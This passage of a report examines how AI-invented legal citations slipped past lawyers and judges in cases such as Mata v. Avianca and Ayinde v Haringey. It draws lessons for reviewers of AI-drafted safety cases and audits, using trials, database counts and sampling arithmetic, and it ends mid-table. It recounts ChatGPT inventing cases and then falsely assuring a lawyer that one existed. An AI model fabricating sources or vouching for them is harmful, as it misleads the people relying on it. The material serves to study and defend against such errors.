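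Several footnotes in Deloitte's Australian report cite private interview records and departmental documents by codes such as "MR18" and "ED75", with the note "held on file". DEWR's checker marked these citations accurate, in some cases adding only that the items were not publicly available. Nothing suggests that any of these records is false, but if one were, neither Rudge nor the newspaper could have discovered it.

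Errors that reviewers catch may also never become public. A regulator's assessor who cannot find a cited test report will usually ask the applicant for it. The applicant can then supply the right report, run the test or delete the sentence, and the exchange stays in the project's files. Nobody has to find out whether a model wrote the citation, and the applicant has little reason to disclose it. In the Australian case, the Department of Finance learned of the errors from the press, even though the government was the client.

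An accident inquiry or a lawsuit could force a company to disclose such records, but perhaps only years after the document was drafted. The review of the Nimrod safety case came only after the aircraft was lost.

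## How invented cases passed lawyers' review in court filings

Courts have published far more about false citations than companies or regulators have. When a lawyer cites a case that does not exist, the judge can order everyone involved to explain under oath how it got into the filing, and can then put their answers in a public decision.

Legal citations are also unusually easy to look up. "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" refers to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which should begin on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. If a different case is on that page, the citation is wrong. Even so, false citations have got past lawyers, their colleagues and sometimes judges.

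### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this time limit. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed what they did next from sworn statements, a hearing and one lawyer's saved exchanges with ChatGPT.

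Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it did without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT invented some each time. Naboulsi's experiment later found the same effect.

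Schwartz had only excerpts and summaries, never a full opinion. He found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase but could not find *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched for it before the first filing or only before a later one. Either way, he then presented *Varghese* to the court without mentioning the failed search.

Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and for large grammatical errors. He did not open any of the cases or ask how Schwartz had found them, although he knew that Schwartz had little experience of federal law. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

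Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. They named seven missing decisions. LoDuca forwarded this reply unread to Schwartz, who read it but assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to access. Castel writes that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after this warning or after the court's next orders.

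The court also searched for the cases, failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. Schwartz compiled the exhibits, which included excerpts from six opinions that ChatGPT had written. LoDuca signed an affidavit stating that the texts might be incomplete because they contained only what an unnamed "online database" had made available. The court therefore received more of the chatbot's output as evidence that the cases existed. The same problem arises with the infusion pump's TR-118 when the drafting tool also writes the report.

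The invented opinions looked roughly right, with docket numbers, the names of real judges and citations in the usual form. But anyone who read a few pages of *Varghese* would have seen that it was fake. It starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into a different man's complaint about being refused boarding, and stops without a conclusion. Another invented opinion cites itself as precedent.

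Castel also looked up the decisions that *Varghese* cites. Several kinds of false citation appear in this one document:

| Citation in the invented opinion | What Castel found | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | No such case; the citation belongs to another one | Fabricated |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 | A Supreme Court case has this name, but its citation is 516 U.S. 217 and it does not discuss bankruptcy | Garbled or fabricated; misattributed if the author meant the real case |
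| *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 | The name and citation are correct, but the case is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct | Misattributed |
| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tsui Yuan Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 | The case is real, but the quoted words are not in it | Misattributed |

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked before giving the cases to the court and that the answer had reassured him. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was false. Castel counted the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. The answer could not have verified the case at either time,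 because it came from the same model that had made the case up.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. The false cases were already notorious when the lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm accidentally listed three of the cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief. They noticed and corrected the mistake themselves.

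### When several people handle a filing

LoDuca was admitted to practise in the court, and by signing the filing he vouched for it. But he was relying on Schwartz, who was relying on ChatGPT. Invented cases have also reached courts in filings that more people handled.

In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a homeless man challenged a London council for not housing him while it reviewed its decision on his case. A law centre represented him and hired a barrister, Sarah Forey, who drafted and signed the legal grounds. She wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the Act says that it "may". She also cited a supporting case called *El Gendi*, but Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, found that no such case exists. The reference number belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. The misreading of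 the Act was even easier to catch, because the relevant subsection is short and the government publishes legislation in a database.

Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts* reports that the council asked the court to make the lawyers pay for the wasted work because they had cited five fake cases and the law centre had not produced copies when asked. A request for copies should have settled the matter in an afternoon, as it should have in *Mata*. Mosby notes in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* that Forey could not explain to the court's satisfaction where the citations came from. Sharp describes the two cases before her, *Ayinde* and another, as involving "actual or suspected" use of AI, so the origin of the false citations is less certain here than in *Mata*, where Schwartz admitted using AI.

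A late handover can leave the last signatory with no time to check the filing. A federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over AI-generated citations, but fined only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who files in a court on behalf of colleagues based elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

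Judges also delegate research. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew their own opinions because they contained made-up citations. Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The false citations got past the judge's office, which is usually the last place where anyone would check a brief.

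### A large firm with its own controls

*Mata* and *Ayinde* involved a small firm and a law centre, but a later case involved Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most profitable law firms in the world. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of companies in the Prince Group. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

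Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised to the judge in a letter (*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026). He wrote that the firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and that the firm tracks who has finished them. They are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires them to check every AI-generated citation independently. He admitted that the firm's staff had not followed this policy.

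The firm's second control was its ordinary review of legal citations, which applies no matter how a lawyer wrote the document. That review missed the AI's errors and other errors that seem to have been at least partly human. Dietderich does not say who did the review, how long they had, or whether they opened the cited decisions.

His list of corrections covers 21 passages of the motion, and many of the changes are to page numbers, dates and volume numbers. The firm had to correct the page references in all four citations of one decision, *In re BYJU's Alpha*. A reviewer who checked only that the case existed and that the citation had the proper form would have missed these errors, but one who turned to the cited pages would probably have noticed at the first or second attempt.

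The firm also corrected the subtitles of a United Nations report and an Amnesty International report cited in a supporting declaration. The incorrect subtitles resemble the paraphrased titles that GPTZero found in KPMG's report. Sullivan & Cromwell says AI caused none of the errors outside the motion, and a person in a hurry could have written both subtitles from memory.

In 2025, another large firm, Latham & Watkins, had a similar problem in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case against the AI company. The firm submitted an expert's statement that cited a real article with a false title and false authors. A reader who searched for that title or those authors would not have found the article.

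### Corrections that keep the false claim

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, an opponent exposed a false citation, and the corrected version was also faulty. The case concerned advancement, in which a company pays someone's legal costs while the dispute is ongoing. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted in January 2026 that they had used a generative AI tool to revise a brief. They had not verified the citations before filing it, and they attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026).

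The lawyers also filed a corrected brief. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) explains that they removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but left some of the statements in place, along with inaccurate descriptions of the cited cases.

By removing the quotation marks, the lawyers turned a false quotation into a misattributed paraphrase, which made the remaining errors harder to catch. A reader can check a quotation by searching the decision for the exact words, but has to understand the decision to see that it does not support a paraphrase.

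Replacing a quotation with a paraphrase can be a proper correction if the source supports the paraphrase. In its own motion, Sullivan & Cromwell appears to have replaced a quotation about irreparable harm with a description in the firm's words. It also changed the citation to a later decision in the same bankruptcy. A reader would have to open that decision to know whether the lawyers had started from it or had looked for it afterwards to support a sentence they had already written. Rudge raised the same doubt about Deloitte's replacement references.

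In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to explain the nonexistent cases in a motion. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* reports that his explanation contained another false citation and that the court concluded AI had probably written it. He then submitted another brief with more false citations. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost without a ruling on the merits of the defence.

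### What a signature commits a lawyer to

American courts have mostly applied existing rules to these cases. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Castel held that LoDuca broke this rule by reading none of the cases. The duty continues after filing, because a lawyer who keeps relying on an argument certifies it again. Schwartz and LoDuca were therefore in a worse position once Avianca told them the cases were missing.

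A breach does not always lead to a penalty. Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, the rule in his court required him to find bad faith, not just poor research. He distinguished an inadequate check, which may be merely unreasonable, from no check at all, which supports a finding of bad faith. When the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. After that, the court can penalise conduct that was merely unreasonable.

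English courts derive a similar duty from professional rules. Sharp holds that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as it does when they rely on a trainee's work. Contempt of court requires knowing that the material is false or lacking an honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough. Negligence can still lead to a costs order or a report to the regulator, and Sharp considers public criticism alone sufficient only in exceptional cases. According to Legal Island's *R (On the Application of Ayinde) v Haringey [2025]*, the case led to wasted costs and a referral to the regulator.

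Sharp extended the responsibility to heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms, who must take practical measures to make sure that their lawyers comply. In future cases, the court may ask whether they took those measures. A written policy may not be enough. Sullivan & Cromwell had one, and Dietderich still accepted responsibility for the inaccurate filing.

The person who signs a court filing has to verify its citations, whichever tool or colleague produced the text, and courts have rejected attempts to pass that duty to someone else. In *Reddy v. Saroya*, a Calgary lawyer had banned AI tools at the firm, but a contractor drafted a court document for the lawyer that contained invented citations. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the Alberta Court of Appeal held that the lawyer "bears ultimate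 responsibility". In the *Ader* case, a court ruled that relying on other people's research is no excuse for false citations, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

### How many cases, and whose

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It listed 1,522 cases worldwide at the end of May 2026. The 50 most recent were dated between 19 and 29 May, which is four or five a day.

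Charlotin records whether a source was fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. False quotations and misrepresented cases are both misattributed citations in this report's terms. His category for decisions that other courts have since overturned corresponds to lapsed citations. Of those 50 cases, 42 involved fabrication, 28 misrepresentation and 14 false quotation, with many filings in more than one category. Most of the fabricated items were precedents, but for one Florida appeal he lists fabricated exhibits or submissions.

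People without a lawyer account for 30 of the 50 cases. A litigant who can't afford a lawyer may have no access to a paid legal database and no colleague to read the draft, so these cases show little about how professional review fails.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines which lawyers appear in the 114 American cases involving lawyers or paralegals that Charlotin had listed by early October 2025. Another 160 American cases involved people representing themselves. She excluded experts, so the *Concord* citation is not in her sample.

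| Size of firm or office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

The total is 129 because some filings involved more than one firm. The court records name the AI tool in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appears in 18 of those 34, but six involve Westlaw tools and three involve LexisNexis tools.

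The table cannot establish that small firms are much more careless than large ones. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would fill much of the table even if every lawyer made errors at the same rate. Comparing the risk would require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each kind of firm files. Small firms may still be at a disadvantage. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and limited support, and Schwartz turned to ChatGPT partly because his firm's database was inadequate.

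The database also leaves out most of the data needed to estimate an error rate. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material and discussed it in more than a passing remark. A case usually has no entry if the opponent never looks up the citation, the judge ignores it, or the parties settle first. He also doesn't count AI-assisted filings whose citations were correct.

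The mix of errors is probably skewed as well. Fabrication is easy to prove, because a search of the right database finds nothing or finds a different case at the same citation. To show that a lawyer has misrepresented a real case, somebody has to read it and argue about its meaning. The counts of 42 fabrications and 28 misrepresentations may therefore reflect what courts notice more than what models get wrong.

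In 39 of the 50 recent cases, Charlotin lists the tool only as "implied", meaning that AI use is inferred. That inference is reasonable when a filing cites six nonexistent cases, but weaker when it contains a single false quotation, which a person could also produce by careless copying.

For the same reasons, growth in the total is hard to interpret. It could come from more lawyers using AI or from judges and opponents checking more often. Contributors send Charlotin cases, and he has built an automated reference checker based on the database, so detection may be improving. A lawyer who withdraws a false citation within Rule 11's 21-day window may never appear in the count.

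## How far the court experience applies to assurance review

The court cases suggest an argument by analogy about assurance documents, with two premises and a conclusion:

- Trained professionals who were personally accountable for their work let invented citations through.
- People who review assurance documents do a similar task under similar pressure.
- Assurance reviewers will therefore let invented citations through too.

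### What the lawyers failed to do

Lawyers have let invented citations through, even at a firm with AI training and a written policy. Charlotin's database can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out drafts that a colleague corrected before filing.

Most of these lawyers seem not to have checked their citations. LoDuca opened none of the cases cited in *Mata*, but Avianca's lawyers searched for them and couldn't find most. The court record is therefore good evidence that professionals skip checks, but weak evidence that they can't recognise a false citation when they do check.

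Scientific reviewers skip checks as well. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, three to five experts reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers containing the 100 hallucinated citations. The reviewers could have looked up any of the references online. The sample includes only citations that reviewers missed, so it can't provide a miss rate either.

Rao and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. Among peer reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly. These figures are self-reported, and *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false references in published papers, points out that nobody had systematically compared such reports with what researchers actually do.

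### Which reviewer resembles which lawyer

How closely assurance review resembles checking a court filing depends on the reviewer. A manager who signs the infusion pump's safety case because he trusts the engineer who prepared it is in much the same position as LoDuca. A regulator's assessor is closer to the court in *Mata*, which did not write the filing, had no stake in its success, and did search for the cases it cited.

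In *Mata*, nobody did a job close to that of an independent safety assessor before the plaintiff's lawyers filed their brief. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for such assessors in the UK, describes their aim as determining independently whether argument and evidence justify the safety case's conclusions. The nearest equivalent in a law firm was Sullivan & Cromwell's routine citation review, which missed the errors in that firm's own filing.

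Deadlines and workloads also differ. Lawyers often have only days before a court deadline, while a safety assessor may have weeks or months but several hundred supporting documents to consider. Bloomfield asks whether inspectors have enough time to do a credible job even now, before AI-drafted cases become common. Checking one citation can also take more skill in assurance. A lawyer can usually check a quotation by opening the court decision it is attributed to, but a reviewer who opens TR-067 has to know that the pump's motor control has changed since the test.

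### Five differences between the settings

The court system also has features that expose false citations lawyers miss in their own review. The table compares these features with what is usual in assurance, which varies by country and industry.

| | Court filing | Safety case | SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent with a motive to check | The other side's lawyers, in most cases | Usually none; the regulator has a duty to check but gains nothing if the case fails | None; the company under examination pays the auditor |
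| Public index of sources | Legal databases and printed reports | For standards and published research, but not for internal tests | None for the company's records |
| Access to the source | Anyone with a database or a law library | The regulator can ask for it; the public usually can't | The auditor sees the records; customers don't |
| Personal penalty | Fines, costs orders, referral to a professional regulator | Possible, especially for a knowingly false statement | Possible professional discipline for the auditor |
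| Public record of errors | Published decisions | Rare outside accident inquiries and prosecutions | Rare |

The most important difference is probably that litigation has an opposing side. Avianca's lawyers were paid to find weaknesses in Mata's brief, and a cited case that could not be found was a serious one. A regulator's assessor may be just as competent, but has other cases waiting and no client who benefits from finding a false citation. A customer who receives a SOC 2 report often wants to approve the supplier quickly.

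A public index helps catch false citations only if someone checks it. The NeurIPS reviewers and the officials who accepted Deloitte's Australian report both had access to one and missed the false citations. Rudge then checked the report's citations without being paid, as an opposing lawyer would have done for a client. This suggests that a published compliance review that cites academic work resembles a court filing more closely than a safety case does, provided someone outside is willing to check the citations.

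Penalties are harder to compare. An engineer or manager may face prosecution after a fatal accident, which is far worse than the $5,000 fine in *Mata*, but the accident may come years later or never happen. Some lawyers still file invented cases even though they risk public embarrassment within weeks, so a more remote penalty probably won't work better.

Court decisions also serve as warnings. Lawyers have read about *Mata* since 2023, and firms have built training around it. Assurance reviewers have no comparable list of cases from their own field, so when they can't find a cited test report, they are likely to assume it was misfiled.

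### Why private evidence is harder to challenge

If a lawyer can't find a decision in the databases, at its printed citation or in the court's own records, it almost certainly doesn't exist. But a test report such as TR-118 may exist even if the manufacturer can't find it, because a supplier may hold it, an engineer may have renumbered it, or it may be waiting for approval. Schwartz assumed that the cases he couldn't find from ChatGPT were unpublished or hard to access, and an engineer would have much better reason to assume the same about TR-118.

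*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A made-up precedent is an error of commission, which a reader can catch by checking the citation against a record such as Westlaw. If the tool misses a relevant precedent, that is an error of omission. The text gives no sign of what is missing, so a reader can find it only by redoing the research.

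The citation to TR-118 is an error of commission, though there is no equivalent of Westlaw for checking it. It also conceals an omission, because nobody ran the door test.

Another difficulty is that the reviewer usually gets the evidence from the party that wants approval. Financial auditors have the same problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, an auditor is "not expected to be an expert in document authentication" but should change or add procedures if conditions indicate that a document may not be authentic.

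That rule depends on something looking wrong, but a report that a model has written in the company's own template, with a plausible serial number and forty rows of readings, may give the auditor no reason for suspicion. *AS 1105* also treats original documents as more reliable than copies or digitised documents, whose reliability depends on the controls over converting and keeping them. But many test reports have only ever existed as files, so there may be no paper original to compare them with.

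The PCAOB has since added a paragraph on information that a company obtains from outside and passes to its auditor electronically. Its staff published worked examples in *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025). Both cover financial audits, not SOC 2 reports or safety cases, but they show how a regulator with long experience of company-supplied evidence treats such evidence. Auditors generally accept a document as genuine unless they have a reason not to.

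A false citation that passes review can also spread. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on software for checking scientific manuscripts, notes that the *GhostCite* researchers found the same fabricated reference in 16 independent papers. Manufacturers often adapt an old product's safety case for its successor. If a regulator has already accepted a case that cites TR-118, the next drafter has even less reason to look for the report.

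### The case that assurance is better protected

An engineer could reasonably reply that assurance has controls that courts lack. The lawyers in *Mata* could cite anything that looked like a precedent, and the court discovered that the cases were fabricated only by searching for them. In a well-run engineering project, a test report has to agree with many other records.

Configuration control gives each document, part and software release an identifier and a version, and records every approved change. Traceability links each requirement to the design that meets it, the test that checks it and the result. If nobody has tested the pump's door, the requirement for the door switch should have no test result, and the team should notice this long before anyone drafts the safety case. An invented TR-118 would have no entry in the document system, no test request, no booking for the test equipment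 and no record of which pump the technician used.

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in its software engineering handbook, describes similar controls for projects that use AI. Teams should document the provenance of every dataset and collection that a retrieval system searches. They should also keep prompts, models, evaluation results and tool definitions under version control so that others can trace and reproduce the work. A drafting tool run under these rules would leave a record linking each citation to its source file.

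Some evidence also comes from outside the company, such as reports from accredited laboratories. An independent body has assessed each laboratory's methods, staff and equipment, and the laboratory keeps its own copy of every report. A reviewer who doubts a report can call the laboratory and ask whether it issued one with that number.

Regulators can also visit sites. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, normally assigns a nuclear safety inspector to a site, and other inspectors cover security and transport. An inspector on site can ask to see the test rig, talk to the person who ran the test and compare a report with the raw data. ONR also gives its inspectors guidance on assessing documents. Dallas's *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (2022) is a guide to assessment, and ONR's *Safety cases* has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps of the Nimrod safety case.

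Direct access to evidence gives a safety assessor an advantage over a judge. A judge who reads a precedent can confirm only what an earlier court wrote, but an assessor can watch a repeat of the door test, which is better evidence than any document. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, an earlier version of *AS 1105*, treats evidence that an auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

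On this view, private evidence may even be easier to verify than public evidence for those with the authority to demand it. The reviewers are also specialists who know what such a test involves, and they can refuse approval until they see the data.

This reply is convincing for a wholly invented report in a tightly controlled project. The controls are weaker in three common situations. First, the drafter may be a consultant without access to the project's records, or a small supplier without a proper document system. Second, the citation may be to a standard or a published study, which the project's records don't cover. Third, the report may be real but the claim about it false. TR-067 has an approved version, a named tester and perhaps an accreditation mark. Configuration control would reveal the firmware mismatch only if someone compared the version in the report with the version in the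 safety case.

The controls also work only if people use them. ONR plans its inspections in a "proportionate and targeted way", and the CAA lets assessors sample according to risk, so much of the evidence behind an approved case may never be inspected on site. Nimrod's safety case passed through an established military airworthiness system. Under NASA's handbook, documentation alone is not sufficient, and projects should also guard against automation bias and measure how well human oversight works, for example by tracking how often people override the system and how long they spend on each task.

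The analogy with courts is therefore strongest for signatories who trust a colleague and for consultancy reports that cite outside literature, and weakest for an assessor who has direct access to a project's records and time to use them. The court record does not show how often reviewers in either setting will miss false citations.

### Experiments on reviewing a model's output

Experiments on reviewers could supply one. They would have to test supervision itself because, as Graydon and Lehman point out, supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and skill at writing doesn't guarantee skill at supervising. An engineer who supervises the model sees a report number already in place and has to decide whether to doubt it. Graydon and Lehman also warn that automation can make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short.

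The closest controlled evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors were given the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

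Three assessors scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors given unmodified recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

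These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores in the other three, the raw gap of 11.6 points would correspond to about 23 points in the affected cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice doing harm and how much from good advice helping. Some doctors might have made the same mistakes without AI.

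*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating that averaged the judgements of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

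Warnings can therefore help, though the interval is also consistent with a small effect. The method may not work for TR-118. Three models can compare a diagnosis with medical knowledge from their training, but that training can't establish whether a manufacturer has tested a door, so all three could rate the sentence as plausible.

Evidence from clinicians using AI drafts in their ordinary work is less controlled but more realistic. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examines 1,570 draft replies to patients. Clinicians used 132 and discarded the rest. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the replies they used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so the clinicians were choosing better drafts on average.

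They seem to have been better at avoiding obvious errors. Wrong patient names and incomplete answers were less common in the drafts they used. Some subtler errors were slightly more common, including failures to refer a patient for urgent care (up 1.1 percentage points) and incorrect clinical guidelines (up 0.9). Each increase amounts to only one or two of the 132 messages, so it could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it would be worrying for assurance, where citing the wrong firmware version or clause is a subtle error.

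Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions, at least when they read images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

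| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

For the same reason, an assurance reviewer who opens ten sound citations in a row may become less careful with the eleventh. But the suggestions were single categories rather than paragraphs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

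*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used material closer to assurance drafting. Participants did writing tasks with an AI-generated plan and draft. The researchers planted errors, such as a missing step, in some of the plans to test whether participants relied on the plans too much. They deliberately excluded from the study errors that arise when the model turns the plan into a draft, which is when a false citation would usually appear.

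None of these studies tested assurance reviewers, and no published experiment seems to have given such reviewers a model's draft with planted false citations and counted how many they caught. Bloomfield also notes a lack of studies of how people and tools review a case together. Given the medical results, it is reasonable to expect automation bias in assurance, but the effect could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because an engineer can't tell from general knowledge that TR-118 is missing, whereas a doctor can often use general knowledge to doubt a diagnosis. It could be smaller because the engineer can settle the question by asking for the report, and a diagnosis seldom has such a simple check.

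### What a sample of citations can catch

A reviewer who is fully alert can still miss a false citation by never opening it. Suppose a safety case cites 400 documents, five of which don't exist, and a reviewer asks for a random sample. Let *N* be the number of documents cited, *K* the number of fabricated ones and *n* the number in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one fabricated document is:

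**P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)**

*C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain none of the fabricated documents. For a sample of 20, it is 380/400 × 379/399 × 378/398 × 377/397 × 376/396, or about 0.77, so the chance of finding at least one is about 23%.

Misattributed citations are harder because opening the document may not be enough. If a reviewer notices each one with probability *d*, a close approximation is:

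**P ≈ 1 − (1 − d × n/N)<sup>K</sup>**

The last column of the table assumes that the reviewer notices half of the misattributed citations opened, so *d* is 0.5.

| Documents opened | Working time at one hour each | Chance of finding at least one of 5 fabricated | Chance of finding at least one of 5 misattributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Half a week | 23% | 12% |
| 100 | Two and a half weeks | 76% | 49% |
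| 180 | Four and a half weeks | 95% | 72% |
| 400 | Ten weeks | 100% | 97% |

The calculation assumes that every document is equally likely to be selected and that each false citation points to a different document. It also assumes that reviewers always recognise a fabrication when they ask for the cited item. That assumption fails if a model also wrote the report, in which case the last column may be the better guide. The figures five and one half are both illustrative, since nobody has measured either for AI-drafted safety cases.

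Finding one false citation is also much easier than finding them all. A sample of 180 contains an average of 2.25 of the five fabricated documents and has a less than 2% chance of containing all five. A reviewer who finds one, asks for a correction and approves the case will probably leave others in place.

Sampling works far better when errors are common. *sciwrite-lint* cites Mogull's review of 15 studies of scientific papers, which found that 14.5% of citations misrepresented their source, most of them seriously. At that rate, 58 of the 400 documents would be misattributed, and a reviewer who opened only 20 and noticed half the errors would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. A small sample can therefore expose a careless drafter, but it will probably miss a handful of false citations in a generally careful document.

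*From Process to Evidence* objects to statistical methods for AI-generated documents because each document is a particular piece of writing, not a sample from a known population. That is a good reason not to infer from one accurate safety case that the tool's next one will be accurate. The objection doesn't rule out sampling within a single case, because the 400 documents it cites are a known population.

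Regulators usually concentrate on the evidence whose failure would do most harm rather than sampling at random, so their chance of finding false citations depends on where those citations are. Suppose the reviewer selects the 60 documents that support the most safety-critical claims and opens 20 of them at random. If all five fabricated documents are among the 60, the chance of finding at least one rises from 23% to 88%. If none of them is, the chance is zero, even if the reviewer opens all 60. If the fabricated documents are distributed independently of the reviewer's ranking, the chance stays at 23%.

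Risk-based sampling is still sensible, because a false citation matters more behind a critical claim than behind a minor one. But ranking claims by harm doesn't necessarily show where a model was most likely to invent something. In the pump's case, that would be where the project had no test to cite.

A reviewer who can guess where errors are may catch more of them than one who checks at random. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written drafts that each contained one planted wrong figure, such as a number from an outdated period or another company. With one lookup per draft, it caught 32% of the errors, about twice the 15% expected from a random lookup. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all. The test used 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups and involved no human reviewers.

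The researchers counted a lookup as three minutes of work and a missed error as ten hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking every line saves time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. Similar arithmetic applies to the safety case. With five fabricated documents among 400, a reviewer spends an average of 80 hours opening documents for each fabrication found. Opening them all is worthwhile if a missed fabrication would lead to more than 80 hours of work, and a single untested door on an infusion pump could easily do so.

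## How to check evidence citations in an AI-assisted draft

No single check would catch all six false citations in the infusion pump draft. The checks in the table test different conditions, so a citation that passes one can still fail another.

| Check | Pump citations it would catch | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
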